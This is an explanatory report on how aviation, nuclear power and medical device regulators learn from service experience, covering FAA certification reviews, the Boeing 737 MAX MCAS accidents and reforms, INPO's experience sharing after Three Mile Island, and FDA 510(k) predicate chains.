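Between 1998 and 2006, three reviews judged US certification to be very safe overall but found weaknesses at almost every step of using service experience to improve it. The National Research Council counted more than 80 large aviation-safety databases worldwide and found none of them, alone or in combination, fully satisfactory. Airlines reported so inconsistently that an apparently new fault might be an old one that one airline had just started reporting. The industry had no widely accepted method for deciding which risks mattered most. The FAA's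 certification service ranked the safety of aircraft in service as its first priority, yet in 1997 it spent 35% of its budget on that and 53% on certifying products.

The committee wanted manufacturers to collect and analyse the data, with the FAA overseeing them, because manufacturers know their designs best and receive reports from all over the world. This makes sense given their expertise, but the company that first judges a fault may also have to pay for the repair, so a lot depends on how closely the FAA checks the analysis.

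The FAA began its own study in January 2001, prompted partly by TWA 800, and published 15 findings in March 2002. Finding 2 was that no reliable process checked whether the assumptions behind a safety assessment held in service. Manufacturers had set brake wear limits from tests of new brakes, for example, although most airliners fly with partly worn ones. An ATR-72 turboprop that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994 had met the most advanced icing standard of its time. The standard did not cover the large droplets that the aircraft encountered, because suitable instruments for measuring them did not exist when it was written.

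According to finding 7, the industry had no widely accepted way to recognise accident precursors, the earlier events that resemble a coming accident. In June 1972 a cargo door failed on an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and a similar failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris in March 1974. The FAA observed that a precursor like the Windsor failure is one report among many until someone searches the records after an accident.

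Finding 8 concerned lessons that the industry had learned and then lost. When a Boeing 727 crashed at Salt Lake City in 1965, its landing gear cut the fuel lines and started a cabin fire. The FAA amended its rule to require fuel lines that could stretch and deform to "a reasonable degree", but explained what that meant only in internal correspondence. The original manufacturer, which knew the reasoning, kept designing for a partly broken fuselage, but some later designs met the rule's wording and not its purpose. In another case, the government rewrote its rules and left out guidance against a propeller fault that had caused accidents in the 1950s and 1960s. Manufacturers proposed designs with the same fault in the 1980s, and an FAA specialist who remembered the accidents had to warn them. Manufacturers can evidently repeat old mistakes even after a standard is updated if the reasons for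 the update are lost.

Under finding 9, the FAA described how fear of lawsuits, punishment and publicity discouraged companies from sharing safety information. One large airline gave much more flight data to an FAA programme than its competitors did. When the data became public, press coverage implied that the airline was less safe than the others, and the airline withdrew from the programme. Removing names from reports reduces this risk but makes the reports less useful to investigators. The 2001 protection covered information volunteered to the FAA, but not information that airlines and manufacturers exchanged with each other.

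The NTSB's review, published in April 2006, examined four accidents, including TWA 800, that killed 715 people and accounted for 60% of deaths on US airlines from 1994 to 2001, excluding the attacks of 11 September. In one of them, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the threads wore away inside a nut that helped control the angle of the horizontal tail. The mechanism came from the DC-9, certified in 1965, and the original maintenance plan called for lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval to about 2,500 hours.

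FAA rules classed the nut as structure, not as part of a system, so nobody had to analyse what would happen if all its threads failed, even when a derivative aircraft went through certification in 1980. The NTSB also found that the FAA did not consistently keep the reasoning behind safety assessments, so later engineers and airlines might not know which assumptions they were overturning. It recommended that the FAA list the safety-critical systems of every new type, include structural failures and human error in assessments, and require monitoring of critical systems throughout an aircraft's life.

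The FAA and NTSB reviews drew mainly on accidents, so they could show that the loop had failed but not how often it had worked. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) is instead a statistical analysis of US airline data from 1990 to 2007. The sample covered 64 airlines, according to a university announcement carried by Newswise. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. An analysis of past records cannot prove that the events caused the improvements, although the pattern fits the FAA's finding about precursors.

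Airlines can miss the warning in a risky landing that ends safely. In March 2000, Southwest flight 1455 ran off a runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* recounts that the pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. Each earlier success had made the method look safer than it was. Madsen nevertheless told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

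## What the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed about certified assumptions

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The model had been in passenger service for less than two years. In both accidents a faulty sensor set off a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered that hazard during certification and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop it. The FAA accepted the assumption before the aircraft entered service and continued to rely on it after the first crash.

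### A hazard rating that depended on the pilots

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Early in the design, Boeing found that the larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the remedy, which combined aerodynamic changes with a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

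MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.

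A safety assessment rates each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload but should not destroy the aircraft. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the rule that no single failure may bring an airliner down. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, linked the "major" rating directly to Boeing's decision to rely on one sensor.

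Boeing based the rating partly on simulator tests, in which engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that caused the movement. On the accident flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore faced several apparent problems at once.

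| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement | Neither crew immediately treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser |
| Pilots promptly trim the aircraft to remove the extra force on the controls | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements, but not all of the last few. The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first |
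| Pilots follow a memorised procedure, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser | The Lion Air crew kept trimming against MCAS until they lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power with the nose already trimmed down, then restored it about half a minute before impact |

The assumptions were not peculiar to the MAX. Boeing used them for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

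Boeing also had evidence against these assumptions. In late 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. The result was a good reason to test the assumption properly, although one slow reaction could not establish how often pilots would respond too late.

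In March 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to work at low speeds as well. Pilots assessed the revised version in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA in a presentation that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures for the revision, and that it had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules.

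### A changed version of an old aircraft

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012 (DOT OIG, 2020), and the FAA granted it on 8 March 2017. The MAX was the latest of several derivatives of an aircraft first certified in 1967. In John Downer's account of airliner safety, a long service record lets regulators concentrate on what is new. But the 737's record contained no evidence about MCAS, so this approach depended on the FAA recognising MCAS as new.

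Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. Citing DOT OIG's findings, AIN (2020), an aviation trade publication, reported that the FAA therefore gave MCAS little emphasis and concentrated on the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the landing gear. Regulators similarly depend on the maker's description when they clear a medical device because it resembles an earlier one.

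Boeing had a commercial reason to stress the MAX's similarity to the previous 737. It wanted pilots of the older plane to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. The FAA approved that plan, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The hazard rating therefore depended on pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

Boeing also did much of the checking itself. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA first kept the review of MCAS but delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process. DOT OIG had found evidence of "undue pressure" on Boeing's ODA staff during the same period, although none of those cases directly concerned the MAX.

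The evidence is stronger that information failed to reach the right people. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. AIN (2021) reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Keeping the approval inside the FAA might not have helped much if its engineers were still working from an outdated description.

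In 2021, the DOT OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. One reason, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, was that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology added to existing models.

### What the FAA knew between the crashes

The first warning came the day before the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft, and on its next flight MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several of the cockpit warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or how the crew had stopped it, so the crew who flew the aircraft the next morning did not know that cutting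 its power had worked.

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It described the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to cut power to the stabiliser and leave it off, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix would be a redesign. Until the redesign was ready, safety would depend on pilots responding as Boeing had assumed they would. On 27 November a Boeing official told the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, that new software might be ready in about six weeks.

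In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA engineers predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The House committee describes this as a 30-year forecast that already allowed for the directive, but Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the period as 45 years. An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix that the FAA expected by July 2019.

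The estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years implied only a small risk in the short term, though it sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding. It equals one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Between the two accidents, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated only about 110 years of service. If the estimate had been right and the risk evenly spread, the chance of another crash in that time would have been about 1%.

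The estimate depended on another assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. Of the two crews then known to have faced the fault in service, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Their experience gave little support for a 99% success rate, although it was not a fair test of the directive because neither crew had seen it. If one crew in ten failed to react correctly, the predicted number of crashes would be ten times higher.

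It is also unclear how widely the estimate was known within the FAA. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later told the House committee that he did not know its details. The FAA declined to tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. When Bahrami briefed the committee's chairman on 14 February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air accident as a "one-off".

The FAA was still learning how MCAS worked when it began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX had entered service, according to The Columbian. FAA staff concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood MCAS or how it interacted with other systems. Yet in a draft review dated 8 February, they found no violation of the rules and called for no corrective action. Managers were still considering the draft when the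 second aircraft crashed.

After that crash, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days. On the evening of 12 March the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed the agency that the two flight paths were similar. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that indicated the flaps had been retracted, and MCAS activates only when they are. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. on 13 March.

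DOT OIG later reviewed those three days. FAA engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft soon after the accident, and one had drafted a preliminary risk analysis, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. But AVweb reports that early information about the aircraft's configuration had suggested that MCAS might not be involved, and it disputes the claim that managers simply overruled their engineers. Waiting for evidence of a common cause is defensible in the days after a second accident, but the FAA's reliance on pilots during the previous four months is harder to defend because the agency already knew that MCAS had played a central part in the first crash.

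### The corrections and the new rules

The aircraft were grounded for 20 months. The FAA signed the order allowing them to return to service on 18 November 2020, according to its updates on the MAX. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time they detect a high angle of attack, and pilots can overcome it with the control column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for a malfunction.

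The NTSB had meanwhile looked beyond MCAS in a report dated 19 September 2019, which made seven recommendations to the FAA. It recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX using all the alerts that a failure might produce, and that manufacturers do the same for every other US-certified airliner whose safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. The second of these meant reviewing earlier approvals, the last step of the feedback loop. The NTSB also wanted the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to have standards developed for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and then to require these systems.

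Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf. It may not delegate a finding of compliance for a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about human behaviour.

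In August 2024 the FAA also completed a rule on system safety assessments. The rule made the criteria for assessing failures more consistent across an aircraft's systems and tightened the treatment of hidden faults, which become dangerous only when something else fails. Guidance issued with the rule replaced a 1988 circular. Much of the rule came from older work to align US and European requirements. The reform was broader than a response to MCAS, where the sensor fault was active rather than hidden and produced obvious symptoms.

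### How much had changed by 2026

The fullest test of the new approach so far is the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, which the FAA approved on 3 August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software and alerts in response to the 2020 act and NTSB recommendations. This is very different from how the FAA handled MCAS, although this is the agency's own account.

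Congress later softened one part of the act. The original text barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. That month, Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft already under review, including the MAX-7 and the larger MAX-10. In exchange, it required an additional angle-of-attack safeguard and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must also add both to existing MAX aircraft, which the FAA had already approved, within three years of the MAX-10's certification.

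Other changes are harder to assess. In 2021 DOT OIG made 14 recommendations about certification and the oversight of Boeing's delegated staff. According to Air Freight News, it had found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of those staff and had limited engineering resources. AIN reported that the FAA agreed with the recommendations and gave planned completion dates. A later DOT OIG audit found that the FAA had only partly met the act's requirements for its whistleblower office, because the office's director still had duties the act did not allow.

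The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In 2019 it took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, but it has since restored that authority. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years, according to the agency. Delegation lets a regulator with limited staff draw on the manufacturer's engineers. The 2020 act keeps delegation but gives the FAA more control over who does the work and what the agency must examine first.

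### A system that corrected itself, or a fault it already knew about?

The more favourable view is that certification rested on reasonable assumptions, two accidents disproved them, and the authorities changed the aircraft and the rules. The Republican leaders of the House committee took a similar view in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), saying that the FAA had followed its process and that the agency and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions. The committee's Democratic staff concluded instead that the process itself was broken, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

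There is some evidence that the FAA now acts faster. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA grounded that model within hours, according to FAA administrator Mike Whitaker. But this was a visible manufacturing failure, and the FAA did not have to judge how pilots would respond to a confusing set of alerts.

The FAA had long known that methods for assessing human error were weak. The 2002 study that found safety assumptions going unchecked in service had also called those methods unsatisfactory, as the NTSB pointed out in 2019. In 2023, DOT OIG found that the FAA had not updated its guidance on assessing risk after an accident for more than a decade and still lacked measured data on pilots' reactions, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. A separate National Academy of Sciences review examined the method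 behind the December 2018 estimate and made 13 recommendations, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

A more recent case raises the same problem. The MAX's engines have a device, new to this generation of the 737, that limits vibration after damage such as a bird strike. In March 2023 it activated on a Southwest Airlines flight from Havana and released oil that filled the cabin with smoke. Boeing's safety board decided this was not a safety concern. In December 2023 the same thing happened on a flight from New Orleans, but this time the smoke entered the cockpit, and the captain struggled to see past the first officer. Both aircraft landed safely. Boeing issued a bulletin to flight crews in February 2024.

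One FAA team wanted airlines to change their take-off procedures until a permanent fix was ready. Another objected that the change could add to pilots' workload and create new risks. In November 2024 an FAA review board decided against immediate action, Reuters reported. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*, DOT OIG's 2026 review of the decision, found that the FAA had followed its procedure, much as it had in certifying MCAS. But the board had not addressed all the concerns of the FAA's own accident investigators, who thought that its risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgement and might not be cautious enough.

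AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that some pilots might still not know about the device's effects, and that training simulators did not adequately reproduce them. Boeing and the engine maker expected to finish a software fix in 2026, but installing it across the fleet may take until mid-2028, more than five years after the first event.

The comparison with MCAS is limited because the smoke has killed nobody, there were no further reports of the device activating up to January 2026, and the proposed interim measure carried its own risks. Still, the FAA again had a known hazard in a new feature, a long wait for a software fix, and an unresolved disagreement about whether pilots could cope in the meantime. The evidence of self-correction is therefore strong for MCAS itself and for the FAA's scrutiny of new designs, but much weaker for how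 the FAA judges the risk of leaving a known fault in aircraft already flying.

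## How nuclear operators have shared experience since Three Mile Island

The Lion Air crew did not know how the previous crew had stopped the same MCAS fault. The American nuclear industry had similarly failed to pass on a lesson in the 1970s. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months later, after a similar failure, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, which wrecked the reactor. The industry then set up a permanent system for sharing lessons between plants.

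### A warning that never reached the operators

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied both reactors. In each, water under high pressure cooled the core, and a tank called the pressuriser controlled the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far. At Davis-Besse the valve stuck open, and coolant escaped. The pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into it. The operators apparently relied on that rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. A backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

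B&W and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that experts had recognised the danger more than a year before the accident. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. The next month a senior B&W engineer warned in an internal memo that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, analysed the same problem and sent his report to B&W in April 1978. B&W took nine months to reply. Neither B&W nor the NRC warned the other utilities.

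At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. A control room light misled the operators into thinking it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The utility had added the light as a fix after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the leak continued for over two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have survived undamaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

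The commission expected the small release of radiation to cause few cancers or none, but it put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more. It described the underlying problem as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues without resolving them or telling those who most needed to know. B&W's silence was part of this problem, but so was the handling of reports at Three Mile Island, where analysts without nuclear training screened those that arrived from other plants and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them. Staff there might also have overlooked a general report on Davis-Besse, though a direct instruction from the reactor's maker would have been harder to miss.

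In its licensing standards, the NRC had also concentrated on breaks in very large pipes, although a 1974 study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. The relief valve was not classed as "safety-related", so the NRC's quality-assurance requirements did not cover it. The commission thought that utilities and regulators had come to equate compliance with safety, and that years without harm to the public had led to a conviction that the plants were safe enough. The record was too short to support that conviction. By the rule of three, 400 reactor-years without such an accident show only that it happens less than about once in 130 years per reactor. With the 72 reactors then operating in the United States, that still allowed one roughly every two years.

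### Screening, peer review and insurance

In its report of 30 October 1979, the commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, review operating experience at every plant, and build an international network to share the results. The utilities had already incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

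INPO first had to deal with the volume of reports. In a 1982 letter, the NRC explained that each utility had to make sure someone screened all events across the industry for relevance to its own plant. American plants alone produced several thousand reports a year, too many for one utility to screen cheaply, so INPO set up a central network to do it.

NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 with a chapter by INPO, says that plants must now file a first report of the most urgent events within six INPO business days. For other events, they have up to about 30 or 90 days. INPO then issues its own reports at four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and INPO's visiting teams check that they have. The lower two levels contain information without recommendations. The system can prevent failures as well as explain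 them. After one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others inspected their own generators before any of them broke down.

About every two years, a peer-review team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant to watch maintenance, question managers and observe control-room crews in a simulator. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of safety is substantially reduced) and tells the company's chief executive the result in private. Utility executives make up INPO's board, so the score is closer to the industry's assessment of itself than to third-party certification.

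Insurance gives the score some force. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect whether it will cover a plant. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and finally suspend the member. A suspended company would struggle to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

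The international network receives far fewer reports. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, runs the International Reporting System for Operating Experience jointly with the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The system began in 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) counted 258 event reports for 2012–2014, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience* gives 246 for 2015–2017. That is just over 80 a year from all participating countries, while American plants alone were sending INPO more than 2,000 a year by 2007.

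The number is low partly because the system is meant to share the events with the most important lessons. National coordinators also meet to discuss recent cases. They heard more than 20 presentations at a meeting in autumn 2025, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025). Published summaries come out much later. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) appeared more than two years after the last events it covered. Operators formed a separate body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. INPO works closely with it, but US export controls have recently limited what INPO can share.

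### What became law

The law requires operators to report certain events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. Companies that join INPO also accept its scores, peer reviews and recommendations as obligations, but these remain industry practices that the NRC does not enforce as law.

The industry and the regulator share responsibility for training. The commission wanted operators to attend institutions accredited by the regulator. Instead, the industry founded its own academy in 1985, and a board that INPO supports decides which plants' training programmes to accredit. In April 1993 the NRC made proper training a legal requirement, and it accepts the board's accreditation as one way to comply. To keep the board independent, no more than two of its five sitting members may come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it examined and put the other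 12, at two plants, on probation until they improved.

This arrangement lets the industry raise its standards without new legislation, but the NRC has to watch the board closely enough to know that accreditation still satisfies the law. NRC staff can observe the board's sessions and join the teams that visit plants.

### Fewer shutdowns, with several possible causes

Automatic shutdowns are a useful measure because they are easy to count and each one means that something has gone wrong. A typical American plant had six a year in the early 1980s, but INPO reported that by 2007 most had none. Over the same period, plants' output rose from 63% to more than 91% of the maximum possible, and workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level.

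The NRC also counts accident precursors, the nuclear equivalent of serious near misses. Its analysts calculate the chance that an event, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety pump, would have led to core damage. If the chance is at least one in a million, the event is a precursor. The NRC found 74 in 2015–2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Precursors provide evidence about accidents that are too rare to count, although the calculation depends on the NRC's models of how plants fail.

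It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from sharing experience, because every American operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the operators' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a shift in regulation towards the most serious risks. Utilities also replaced worn equipment, and they had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns even without INPO.

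Some of the more specific evidence suggests that INPO's attention helps but that the gains may fade. Failures of main generators (the machines that produce a plant's electricity) doubled between 1999 and 2003, so INPO began special visits in 2004. It stopped them when performance improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 after new problems appeared. Emergency diesel generators may be following the same pattern. INPO made backup and outside power a priority in 2014 and downgraded it in 2018. The NRC attributed 16 precursors in 2022–2024 to diesel generators, matching the highest three-year figure on record. However, the NRC found no statistically significant trend, and neither case proves that the reduced attention caused the later failures.

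### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The coolant contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a much larger leak than in 1977.

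This time the industry already had the relevant information. Leaks of this kind had been causing notable events since the early 1980s, some involving corrosion, and in 1998 the industry had set up a programme to write guidance on deteriorating materials. The plant did not use this knowledge properly. INPO's teams visited plants about every two years, so they had presumably been to Davis-Besse while the corrosion was growing, but their peer reviews did not prevent it.

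INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture, meaning the priority its managers and staff gave to safety. In 2002 it told every American plant to discuss the case with managers and supervisors, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and resolve any abnormal condition it couldn't readily explain. INPO later checked each plant's response. In 2003 it began detailed reviews of corrosion and leaks at plants with this type of reactor. It published principles for a strong safety culture in November 2004 and made them the foundation of its evaluation criteria in May 2005, just over three years after the discovery. But safety culture is much harder to measure than the thickness of a steel lid, and later evaluators could still mistake good answers for good practice.

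### Shared fate and secrecy

INPO says utilities cooperate because any one utility's actions affect all of them. Three Mile Island lowered confidence in the whole industry, and a serious accident can bring new rules for every plant. The companies also share an insurer. INPO had only 27 members in 2007, few enough for chief executives to know who was falling behind. Many utilities had also sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping another plant, whereas frontier AI developers compete for many of the same customers.

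Nuclear operators also have more to gain from pooling experience than airlines do, because there are far fewer reactors than airliners and, as Downer argues, the service record of reactors is a much weaker guide to their safety.

Yet the utilities also had a shared fate before 1979, and the lesson of Davis-Besse still did not spread to other plants. The accident at Three Mile Island showed them how much they could lose, and INPO gave them a way to act on it. Shared fate can also encourage utilities to hide problems, because bad news about one plant may damage the reputation of all of them.

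INPO's members agree not to distribute its evaluations outside their own organisations and to avoid using them in lawsuits. There is a reasonable case for this, because publicity can discourage candour, as it did with the airline that left the FAA's data programme. But the restrictions mean that people who live near a plant cannot read its evaluation, although an insurer can. Independent researchers cannot test whether low scores predict later trouble, so much of the evidence that peer review works comes from INPO itself.

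The NRC's public reports and inspections make up for some of this. INPO also encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a plant to report, it must make sure someone reports it. But the NRC's published ratings do little to distinguish plants. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

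In 2026 NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, the public part of the system, partly in response to an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". The staff say the changes would let inspectors focus on what matters most for safety. If the changes also lead to fewer inspections, the public will depend more on INPO's confidential evaluations.

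## Medical device recalls and the clearance of new devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with far more products than American nuclear operators, who share lessons among fewer than 100 reactors. Between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 new devices a year through a single route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. Under this route, the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, its predicate. The predicate therefore serves much of the purpose that a written standard serves elsewhere. If a predicate turns out to be dangerous, makers can keep using it as the benchmark for new devices unless somebody stops them.

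### Equivalence to an earlier device

Congress created the system for regulating medical devices on 28 May 1976. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) explains that the FDA sorts devices by risk, from class I (tongue depressors) through class II (powered wheelchairs) to class III (pacemakers). A class III device needs premarket approval, which requires the maker to run a clinical trial and provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices go through the 510(k) process instead, often with only laboratory tests.

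The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) sets out the legal test for clearing a new device by comparison with an older one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may be a device sold before the 1976 law or one that the FDA later cleared by the same kind of comparison. A maker can also combine features from several predicates.

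Small differences can add up along such a chain, a process critics call "predicate creep". Differences built up in a similar way between the 737 MAX and the 1967 aircraft whose certificate it extended. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in February 2009. They found a network of 50 devices under 15 FDA product codes, including the codes for operating tables and surgical gauze. The oldest was a 1981 instrument for freezing tissue. A new product code suggests that a new technology or use has entered the chain, but it doesn't prove that the resulting device is unsafe.

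A new device that combines features of several predicates can differ more from earlier devices. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, had three features that the FDA had accepted separately in other devices. Nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination, according to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, and DePuy had to recall the implant because it shed particles.

The best evidence of how far these chains of predicates extend comes from surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak or damaged tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 through their predicates to 400 earlier devices. About 97% of those descended from six meshes sold before the 1976 law, when makers did not have to prove that a device was safe. A typical new mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

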